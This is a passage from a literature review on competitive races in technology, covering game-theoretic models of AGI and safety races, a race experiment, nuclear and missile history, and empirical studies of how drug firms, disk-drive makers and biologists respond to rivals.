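*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models a race in which both sides suffer the harm. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c* when AGI arrives.

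Accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and in an assurance game if it is less. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so accelerating alone adds 2. The table shows what one country expects for two values of *c*.

| Country's pace and rival's pace | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
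| Both baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Rival accelerates alone | 3 | 1 |

When *c* is 1, a country does better to accelerate, whatever its rival does. When *c* is 3, it prefers the baseline pace if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to keep to that pace too. However large *c* is, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will also accelerate, because it suffers *c* either way. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could change if a second racing country added to the danger. In the example, the second country would have to add more than 2 to *c* before holding back became the better response.

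In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, if the baseline pace brings good returns in the meantime, and if being first is not worth too much more than being second. Suppose the returns before AGI are the same at either pace, and cheating in one round leads both countries to accelerate permanently. With *c* equal to 1, a country that cheats eventually loses 1 in exchange for a head start worth 2, but the head start helps only if AGI arrives in that round. The country therefore gains from cheating only if the chance of AGI arriving in a round is above 50 percent. If a round is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond, slower detection makes AGI more likely to arrive within a round, just as AGI being closer would.

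### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put paid volunteers into a race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Each participant played a company competing against one rival. Each round, both chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

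If both players chose the safe option in a round, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose the unsafe option, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only the winner risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30 percent risk.

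Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, in a plan registered beforehand, that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their behaviour. But participants in both groups chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

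The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after the first results differed from their model's predictions. Its members played unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than either original group in simple comparisons. But 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, and the difference in unsafe play was not significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other traits. The 10 percent group also had less reason to be careful. The researchers' formulas give two players in that group an expected payoff of about 61 units each if both always play unsafe and 59 if both always play safe. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, the expected payoff for two players who always play unsafe is only 7 units each.

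The findings about rivals come from exploratory analysis, which was not planned in advance. After a rival's unsafe move, a participant who had just played safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of playing unsafe next. This could be partly because some paired players both prefer the unsafe option and so seem to copy each other. In the preregistered regression, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others overall, the figure is 1.3 times, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

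The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this result was barely significant in one version of the full regression (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). The estimates are reversed for participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, with those ahead more likely to play unsafe again. All the predictors together explain little of the variation in people's choices.

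The experiment also cannot show that competition made people less careful, because every participant had a rival and no group played alone for comparison. It does show that people in a race often take large risks even when playing safe would earn them more. Against a rival who always played safe, a participant in the 90 percent group could expect 59 units from always playing safe and about 12 from always playing unsafe.

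These results carry over to companies only loosely. The participants played for a few pounds over about ten rounds, with no customers, regulators or reputation to worry about. They also knew exactly how dangerous each choice was, while AI companies have to estimate both the danger and their rivals' behaviour. More importantly, a player could escape the setback by losing, so at the highest risk the researchers' model favours a strategy that starts safely and stays half a step behind an unsafe rival. Coming second would not protect a company from a shared catastrophe. The experiment therefore fits product failures and lawsuits better than the disasters in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

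### When competition rewards caution

Competition need not reduce safety if customers or regulators can see which products are safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued only that competitive pressure *could* lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it does so because precautions always slow a team down. Suppose buyers can see a team's precautions, and the extra sales make up for half of the lost progress. In the example with two teams and a 50 percent chance of disaster, both teams would then choose complete safety. If the extra sales more than made up for the lost progress, the teams would compete to be the safest.

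Regulators can have a similar effect by making unsafe work unprofitable. In Han and colleagues' model, a team caught working unsafely earns nothing for that step. With the values they use for a distant prize, an unsafe team earns 2.4 per step against a safe rival, compared with 1 if both are safe. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, monitors would have to catch about 58 percent of unsafe steps to remove this advantage. Minor accidents may also discourage unsafe work. Abraham and colleagues note that they could provoke a public backlash that slows a country's progress and reduces the advantage of going first.

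Competition can make firms wait too long as well as release too early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can release an AI system now or test it first. An early release wins a larger share of the market, but it also shows the other firm whether the technology is safe. If the firms use similar technology and private testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to take the risk, even when their combined profits would be higher if both released immediately. If testing is reliable, the larger market share can tempt both to release too early. Similar technology makes this more likely, because a firm whose system turns out to be safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and so gains more from having released first.

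Choi and colleagues suggest making a firm's share of legal liability for harm equal to its share of the combined benefit to itself and its customers. If customers gain half as much as the firm earns, for example, the firm should pay for two-thirds of any harm. This would be enough for a monopoly, but two firms competing for customers could still release too early, so regulators would also need to reduce the advantage of being first or control releases directly.

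This is a theoretical argument, not evidence that buyers reward safety. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it causes further harm. Customers and courts can punish a company only if they survive its failure, and they would not survive the kind of catastrophe that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have in mind.

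## What happens when competitors must guess how far their rivals have come?

The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could see exactly how far their rival had gone. Most competitors have to guess from a few public results, rumours and spying. A wrong guess can speed up a race as much as real progress, because competitors set their pace by what they believe.

### The security dilemma

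Even when states can count each other's weapons, they must guess what the weapons are for. Jervis used the term "security dilemma" for the way a state's efforts to protect itself often make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid Germany's coast and cut off its trade and colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw it as a weapon of attack. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring the British any nearer to Berlin.

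The dilemma is worse when governments do not recognise it. A government that thinks its own arms are obviously defensive may take a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. When senators questioned US Secretary of State Dean Acheson about the NATO treaty in 1949, he suggested that only a guilty nation would feel threatened by it. Planners may also overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the Persian-Afghan border, but did not mention the possibility that neither would.

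How a government responds to an uncertain threat depends partly on what it could lose by waiting. In Jervis's account, opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. Trusting a rival too much is also dangerous. In the 1930s Britain treated Hitler's Germany as an insecure country with limited grievances, and its attempts at conciliation helped an aggressor.

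*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the similar concern that foreign governments might develop AI more recklessly to keep pace with the United States. It discusses how the United States could show that it would not threaten its adversaries' existence, even if it had AI systems that could easily overwhelm them. But this promise would be hard to check because intentions are harder to inspect than ships.

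### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission less than a year earlier, and many Allied scientists feared that Germany was ahead. This fear helped start the Manhattan Project, which consumed 0.4 percent of US GDP by 1944.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite the Manhattan Project as a case where uncertainty about a rival led a government to favour speed over safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The team showed this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test.

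Germany, however, was barely competing. In 1942 its officials had decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb, and its scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies found strong evidence of this only in November 1944, when Alsos, an American intelligence mission, seized scientific papers in Strasbourg. The papers convinced Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, that Germany was not close to building a bomb.

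The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around the end of 1944, after hearing that Germany had given up on a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and the work continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Emery-Xu and colleagues say he wrote this in a letter to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died in 1945 and the source they cite is a 1947 *Newsweek* article.

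The mistaken guess better explains why the project began than why it continued. By the time the Allies learned the truth, the United States had nearly finished the weapon and was still at war with Japan.

### The missile gap

In the 1950s the United States again overestimated a rival, the Soviet Union, which encouraged the mistake. The Soviets tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. That month, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Soviet leaders hoped the United States would believe it was far behind, abandon the race and give in to their demands.

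The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. The United States tested its own intercontinental ballistic missile in 1958 and began building more. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the estimates were wrong. The United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Learning this did not stop the build-up, although decisions made while it still feared it was behind may explain part of it.

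Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this case with the space race, in which a public success provoked the competition. Before Sputnik, American officials had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. The launch changed his mind, and the first American satellite followed four months later. The two cases are hard to separate, though, because the rocket that launched Sputnik was a modified ICBM, so its success made the exaggerated missile estimates easier to believe.

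### What silence from a rival means

Competitors must also interpret a rival's silence. Hopenhayn and Squintani model two firms that each improve an invention in secret. Improvements arrive at random and vary in size. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has, which leaves the other worse off. Waiting may lead to a better invention, but it costs money and gives the rival a chance to patent first.

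In equilibrium, each firm patents as soon as its invention is worth more than a threshold, which falls over time. At the start, a rival that hasn't patented probably has little to patent. After a long silence, a firm can infer that its rival's invention is still below the threshold but is now more likely to be just below it, so one more improvement might be enough for the rival to patent. The longer the silence lasts, the more a firm fears that its rival will patent first, and the more willing it is to patent a modest invention.

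For example, suppose improvements arrive once a year on average and each adds an average of 1 to an invention's value. Their sizes follow an exponential distribution, so small improvements are more common than large ones. Research costs 0.2 a year, the discount rate is 20 percent and the loser gets nothing. A firm without a rival would wait until its invention was worth 4. For a firm with a rival, Hopenhayn and Squintani's formulas give a threshold that starts at about 3.5 and falls towards 0.67 as the rival stays silent.

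If the firms could see each other's inventions, they would patent much sooner. Each would try to act just before the other, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's contest to adopt a technology. In the example, the race would end by the time the two inventions were worth a combined 1.33. Secrecy therefore delays patents and makes the patented inventions more valuable. But the model takes the pace of each firm's research as given, so it explains when firms reveal their results, not how hard they work.

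A long silence may also mean that there is no active rival. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) models competitors who each enter at a random time that the other cannot see. Secrecy again tends to reduce the losses from pre-emption, but competition does not simply intensify over time.

### When knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues study what competitors' information does to the risk of a shared disaster. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and each can improve its performance by taking fewer precautions. This extends Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which more information could increase the danger. In the earlier model the better performer always wins, but here luck matters too. If the states' performances, meaning capability minus safety, are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state's chance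 of winning is

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here *m* is decisiveness, meaning how strongly performance determines who wins. A state 0.2 ahead in performance has a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 percent when *m* is 6 and 98 percent when *m* is 20.

The table shows the chance of disaster when both states know each other's capability. Enmity is set at 0.9, meaning that each state considers its rival's success almost as bad as a disaster. A state that leads by 1 in capability can take every precaution and still match a rival that takes none.

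| Leader's advantage in capability | *m* = 3 | *m* = 6 | *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 63% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 46% | 54% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 4% |

When the states are level, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a state's chance of winning by *m*ε/4, where *m* is decisiveness. If each state weighs this against the extra danger, as in the earlier model, it chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), where *e* is enmity, or complete safety if that value exceeds 1. Greater decisiveness therefore makes a close race much more dangerous.

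Overestimating a rival does the most harm when a state is far ahead. With *m* equal to 6, a state that knows it leads by 1 chooses complete safety. If it wrongly believes its rival is level with it, it chooses a safety level of only 0.37. It is still very likely to win, but its technology has a 63 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A competitor that learns it is far behind may give up, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note from earlier research. In their own model a state cannot quit, and whether it becomes more careful depends on enmity. With *m* equal to 20, a state that thought the race was level and then learns it is hopelessly behind raises its safety level from 0.20 to 0.55 if enmity is 0.5, but only from 0.11 to 0.15 if enmity is 0.9.

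All these figures assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow the loser's choices to affect safety as well, the race becomes more dangerous whatever the states know.

Publishing capabilities may reveal a wide gap, which reduces the danger, or a close race, which increases it. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which capabilities are public with races in which each state knows only its own. They use *m* for how strongly capability, rather than luck, decides the winner. In their main simulation, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. States that discover they are level gain little by cutting safety if luck matters a lot, but the same discovery makes both reckless if a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

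Decisiveness may rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a race and secrecy safer near the end. But they judge decisiveness by how certain scientists and officials sounded, so this history illustrates their model but doesn't test it.

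### Why competitors advertise, exaggerate or hide results

Competitors can try to influence what their rivals believe. One with a large lead may reveal it to discourage others, and one that has made little progress may exaggerate it, as Khrushchev did. A competitor may also hide its progress to avoid provoking a response. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the country avoided a race by keeping the weapons secret.

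Rumours can provoke a response even without an announcement. OpenAI says it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*).

A laboratory that discovers a danger faces a harder choice, because warning others can also advertise its progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders protect their systems, but competitors also learned that Anthropic had a model that could find them. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing".

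In Ding's model, a laboratory that has proof of a danger can publish a warning or stay silent. Its rival accepts the proof but does not know whether the laboratory has also made a valuable technical advance. In Ding's example, 70 percent of laboratories with such proof have made such an advance, and the rival gains from speeding up if it thinks the chance that the laboratory has made one is above 60 percent.

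If every laboratory issued a warning, the rival would always speed up. Advanced laboratories would lose most from this, so many of them would stay silent. Most warnings would then come from less advanced laboratories, so the rival would no longer gain from speeding up. In equilibrium, only 18 percent of advanced laboratories and 28 percent of less advanced ones issue warnings, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of those warnings.

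Rewarding laboratories for warnings produces more warnings but also more racing. If a laboratory's return from a warning rises from 4 to 7 in the example, the rival speeds up after every warning. The warnings then slightly increase the risk of an accident instead of slightly reducing it. Ding finds that a confidential channel to defenders works better. When the return is 4 and laboratories can choose either channel, they issue more warnings in total. The rival speeds up after only 8 percent of the public ones, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

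In Ding's model, voluntary warnings always reduce risk when there are no outside rewards. Warning others has drawbacks for a laboratory, including the competition it provokes, so a laboratory would warn them only if doing so made a shared accident less likely. But publicity is an outside reward, so a laboratory that attracts customers by announcing dangers might issue warnings that increase the overall risk.

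### When rivals dismiss a true warning

Ding assumes that the rival believes the danger is real. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines what happens when the rival suspects exaggeration. Two laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger. They decide whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. Each has reason to distrust the other's warnings, because a false alarm could persuade it to slow down while its rival continues.

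Suspicion can make a true warning useless. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of serious danger. A laboratory always warns its rival when the danger is real, but raises a false alarm half the time when there is none. After a warning, the chance of real danger is only 33 percent. If the rival will begin a safety project only when the chance is above 50 percent, it will ignore even a true warning.

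The early-warning model predicts a "hysteresis trap," in which laboratories set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce coordinated action. Sharing only the most alarming evidence can make this worse by reducing trust in all shared evidence.

A warning is most credible to a rival that can almost check the evidence itself. Suppose the rival in the example has tests that would expose three-quarters of false alarms. If a warning passes these tests, the chance of real danger rises to 67 percent, and the rival begins the project. But the first laboratory to see a new danger may be one that is far ahead, and its rivals are then least able to check its evidence.

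Competitors may keep racing even if they believe the danger is real. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited AI disaster would do little to slow a race in which being first is worth far more than being second. To slow the race, the disaster would have to change the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for harm.

### When transparency calms a race

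Transparency is more likely to slow a race when it reveals that a feared rival is far behind or has stopped, and more likely to speed it up when it reveals that rivals are almost level and a small lead could decide the result. Even reassuring news may come too late if a competitor has already found other reasons to continue, as happened in both American cases.

Competitors can also be open about their restraint without publishing their technical progress. Jervis argued that inspection can ease the security dilemma when each side is willing to cooperate if the other does. Inspection relieves immediate fears and warns of later dangers, although it cannot guarantee that a rival's intentions will stay the same. In an assurance game, a competitor needs to find out in time to respond if its rival breaks the limit, but it does not need to know how the rival's technology works. Inspectors could therefore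 tell both sides whether the limit is being kept and keep the technical details confidential. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would have to keep watching both sides, because each would still be tempted to race after the other had stopped.

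## How do firms and scientists respond to rivals' results in established fields?

In the models of technology races, a competitor may speed up, give up or change nothing after a rival succeeds. Economists have looked for these responses among drug companies, computer hardware makers and biologists. They found clear signs of racing among scientists competing to publish, but hardly any in drug companies' research budgets.

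### Reaction or common cause?

When two competitors speed up together, one may be reacting to the other, or both may be reacting to the same opportunity. In *Racing to Invest* (1999), a chapter in a volume from Britain's Office of Health Economics, the economist Iain Cockburn compares a race in drug research to the Klondike gold rush. Prospectors who arrive in the same month may seem to be chasing each other when they are all responding to news of gold. In drug research, the news might be a university's discovery of a new enzyme pathway.

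Suppose a discovery gives each of two firms a reason to spend 20 more on research. If they ignore each other, each raises its spending by 20. Now suppose the discovery justifies only 10 more, but each firm also adds half of its rival's increase. Each again raises its spending by 20, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. Economists call the difficulty of distinguishing these two cases using only the firms' spending the reflection problem.

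Another chapter in the OHE volume, by Towse and Leighton, shows how easily a common cause can look like a reaction to a rival. They studied 19 new types of drug sold in the UK. The average gap between the first and second drug of a type fell from 6.5 years for types first sold in the 1960s to two years for those first sold in the 1990s. Developing a drug usually takes much longer than two years, so most followers of the 1990s drugs must have started before the first drug went on sale, in response either to a rival's earlier progress or to the same science. The sample also exaggerates the change because it includes only types with at least two drugs, so a type launched in 1997 could qualify only if its second drug arrived quickly.

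Researchers can separate the two explanations by measuring the common opportunity and allowing for it, or by studying news about one rival that arrives at an unpredictable time. They can also compare competitors with people who do similar work but gain less from being first, or run an experiment that changes only what people believe about their rivals.

### Drug companies' research budgets

Cockburn and Henderson tried to measure the common opportunity in *Racing to Invest* (1994), the study that Cockburn's chapter describes. Five American and five European drug companies, which together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, gave them confidential records covering 20 years. The records showed spending on individual research programmes, such as the search for one type of blood pressure drug. To identify new opportunities, the researchers found the 100 most cited life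 science papers each year and treated each one as a discovery that might have started a race.

A drug programme's budget depended almost entirely on its budget the year before, and slightly on the company's sales of similar drugs. Cockburn's chapter reports no correlation between a programme's budget and rivals' spending, while the 1994 abstract describes a weak one after allowing for common opportunities. Neither result fits a race in which each company spends more because the others do.

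A company whose rivals were 10 percent more productive than average was about 2 percent more productive itself. This suggests that rivals' discoveries did not use up the opportunities, which would have left the company with fewer patents for its money. Cockburn and Henderson concluded that companies learn from each other's research. This result is harder to interpret than the one about spending, because a fertile area of science could also make every company more productive. The researchers allowed for new technological opportunities, but they may not have captured all of them.

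The spending result has other weaknesses. Companies typically fund a programme steadily for three to five years, so an annual budget may barely change even when a rival's success leads scientists to use the money differently. The study also covers only drug discovery, which it measures by patents, and companies may compete differently once they begin testing drugs in people.

A weak average correlation could also hide strong reactions in opposite directions. If half the companies raised their spending by 10 percent after a rival did and the other half cut theirs by 10 percent, the average response would be zero. Cockburn's example is a runner who starts 20 metres behind an equally good opponent and gives up. Some drug companies may likewise have cut back when they were behind, while others spent more.

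### Disk drives and high-end computers

*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found more evidence of racing among disk-drive makers. Firms trailing the technological leader innovated more than the leader did, even after accounting for technological opportunities, firms' access to money, and turnover among firms.

The pattern reverses the one in Harris and Vickers' model, where the leader works harder than the follower. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, models a race in which a firm's past research continues to help it and the firm that is behind sometimes works harder to catch up. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can ease off. Doraszelski cites Lerner's study and Khanna's (1995) *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry* as evidence that real firms try to catch up.

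But a trailing firm might innovate more for reasons largely unrelated to a race. Progress may be easier because the leader has already shown what works, and the leader may have less to gain from a new product that would replace its own. Igami studied hard-disk makers between 1981 and 1998 and found that established firms were slow to innovate, even though they had strong reasons to pre-empt new entrants and could innovate more cheaply. Their reluctance to take sales from their existing drives explained at least 51 percent of the timing gap between them and the entrants. This estimate comes from a model of how firms plan ahead, so it depends on that model being roughly right.

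Lerner also found some evidence that rivals mattered. The difference in innovation between leaders and followers was smaller among firms that made drives for their own use, and when there were many entrants. In both situations a firm has less reason to watch any one competitor. If trailing firms innovated more only because catching up was easy, it isn't obvious why the difference would shrink in these situations.

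### When a competitor's drug fails

Failed drug trials provide a cleaner test, because the news concerns one rival and arrives on a known date. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) examined whether companies were more likely to abandon a drug project after a competitor abandoned one of its own. The study covered more than 10,000 projects between 1997 and 2014, all in phase II trials, which are usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients.

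When a competitor's drug fails, its rivals have more of the market left to them, which is a reason to continue. But if a company's own drug works in a similar way, the failure suggests that the company's drug may fail too. Krieger separated these effects by comparing failures of drugs for the same disease with failures of drugs that acted on the same biological target in the same way.

| Competitor's failed drug | Change in the company's rate of abandoning its own project over about the next six months |
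|---|---|
| Same disease, different biological approach | No significant change |
| Different disease, same biological approach | 17% higher |
| Same disease, same biological approach | 109% higher |

Companies abandoned an average of 1.2 percent of projects each quarter, so a 109 percent increase would bring the rate to about 2.5 percent. Krieger gives a more recent example from spring 2018, when the drug company Incyte announced that a cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug, citing that failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers, which had acquired its own version in a deal worth $1.25 billion, ended three trials.

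Krieger compared each project with others of the same age, for the same disease, that had not had such news recently, so a sudden change in demand for treatments would affect both groups. Companies did not abandon more projects before the competitor's announcement, though they might have if they had all been responding to some earlier discovery.

A shared cause of failure is harder to rule out. If two drugs rely on the same biological approach and it does not work, both may fail at about the same time, and the second company may stop because of its own results rather than its rival's. Krieger repeated the analysis with projects that were less likely to have failed independently and concluded that such coincidences did not explain the findings.

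Companies responded to having fewer competitors only when few others were developing drugs for the same disease. In those markets, the failure of a drug that used a different approach made a company significantly more likely to continue developing its own. A company gains much more from losing a rival if it may end up with the market almost to itself than if 20 others remain.

Otherwise, companies mostly treated a competitor's failure as information about the technology. They quit after a rival had dropped out, even though any project that succeeded would then face less competition, whereas firms in the patent-race models quit because a rival is winning. Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have spent another 1,683 quarters on phase II trials, an increase of 3.7 percent, and that the learning shifted more than $2 billion of research spending.

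### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and objective measures of quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used 20,434 structures from the archive to study whether competition makes scientists rush.

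They estimated how many citations each protein was likely to attract, using only information available before anyone had worked out its structure. They compared promising proteins, near the top of the ranking (the 90th percentile), with proteins near the bottom (the 10th). About 6 percent of the less promising proteins were in a race, meaning that a second team had already deposited the same structure when the first team's became public. The share was 3.8 percentage points higher for the promising proteins. Teams also went from collecting data to depositing a structure about two and a half months faster for the promising proteins, and the quality of the results was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

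More promising proteins may be harder to study, but allowing for their size and complexity changed the estimate for quality by only about 10 percent. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups tasked with cataloguing many kinds of protein. These groups published only 19 percent of their structures in journals, compared with 83 percent for other teams, so they had less reason to care about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but by much less. Using these groups as the comparison, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and saved more than four months.

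Human proteins provide another test, because their medical uses attract more teams. They were 3.3 percentage points more likely than other proteins to be in a race. If competition was the only reason that teams handled them differently, it shortened the work by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. That assumption may be wrong, since scientists might also hurry a medically useful result for the sake of patients.

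Teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were no worse, which fits less neatly with the other results. Hill and Stein explain that scientists respond to the rivals they expect, so a team may rush because of a rival that does not exist or take its time because it has not heard of a real one. Whether a race actually happened is therefore a poor measure of how much pressure the scientists felt.

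Hill and Stein tested the effect of these expectations directly by asking structural biologists to imagine a project with early results. They told some of them that the chance of another team working on something very similar was below 10 percent, and others that it was above 90 percent. The first group expected to take 17 months to finish, and the second expected to take 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of care. Hill and Stein assigned the versions at random, so a shared scientific opportunity could not explain the differences.

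Only 309 of the roughly 3,000 biologists Hill and Stein contacted completed the survey, and people may not do what they say they would. But when Hill and Stein extended the survey to other fields, from ecology to social psychology, scientists in every field said they would finish sooner if they expected a rival. In most fields, they also said they would do fewer checks.

Other teams can improve rushed protein structures. In Hill and Stein's data, later deposits of the same proteins recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. But improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and repeating the whole experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on such improvements since 1971.

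### What a scientist loses by coming second

The penalty for losing a race to publish is smaller than this rush suggests. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a separate study of the same archive, compared teams that narrowly lost a race with those that won. The losers received 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. In an earlier version, Hill and Stein (2023) found that losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all, and concluded that these contests are not winner-take-all.

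Scientists greatly overestimate how many citations they would lose if a rival published first. They told Hill and Stein that a project beaten to publication would get 59 percent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school. A scientist with an even chance of losing a race would therefore expect to lose about 30 percent of a winner's citations, when the true figure is closer to 10 percent. This mistake may cause part of the rush. If so, publishing the real penalty might slow some teams down without any agreement between them.

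Still, citations may understate the stakes, since a top publication can also help a scientist get a job or a grant. The comparison includes only teams that had almost finished when their rival's structure became public, and these teams had little to save by quitting. A team that lost earlier might well have abandoned the project.

### When racing appears in the data

Competitors speed up most clearly when they agree on the goal and can reach it sooner by taking less care. Structural biologists, Hill and Stein note, have a well-defined list of unsolved proteins and largely agree on which ones matter. Hill and Stein expect racing to affect quality less in fields where good results come from unpredictable breakthroughs, because extra time would not reliably improve the work. In the survey, scientists expected more competition on promising projects, and the increase was larger among structural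 biologists than in other fields. This suggests that racing is stronger in the archive's data than in most of science.

Racing is hardest to find in drug discovery, where there are many prizes and a rival's discovery may help a company's own research. Towse and Leighton's sample of 19 types of drug included 81 followers, meaning drugs that arrived after the first of their type. The sample shows that a market can support several drugs of the same type, whereas Fudenberg and colleagues' prediction that a laggard quits requires a prize that repays only one firm. It does not show how often a second drug arrives, because Towse and Leighton chose only types that had followers.

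None of these studies directly shows a firm quitting because a rival has pulled too far ahead. The companies in Krieger's study gave up after bad news about a technology, and most of the scientists who lost a race published anyway. The disk-drive makers in Lerner's study responded to being behind by innovating more. Firms may still often give up at an early stage, but a firm that never starts a project leaves little trace in records of spending or results.

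The response to a rival's announced success is also harder to study than the response to a failure. A rival's failure can discourage a company by suggesting that the technology may not work, but it can also encourage the company by removing a competitor. Because these effects push in opposite directions, Krieger could tell which was stronger. After a success, a company learns that the approach works and may also fear falling behind, and both can make it speed up. To separate the two, even with exact dates, a researcher would need to find companies that learned the technical lesson but had no reason to fear the rival, much as Hill and Stein found biologists who had little interest in being first.

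## Do AI companies time their releases by their rivals'?

AI companies have a strong commercial reason to keep releasing new models, because many customers soon leave an old model for a rival's newer one. It is harder to show that a company chose a particular launch date because of a rival. Insiders have described a few such decisions, but other launches that look like responses may be coincidences.

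### How fast a model loses customers

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. The records cover 358 models from 41 model developers between February 2024 and October 2026. The paper calls a model "frontier" if it ranks in the top tenth of available models when it goes on sale.

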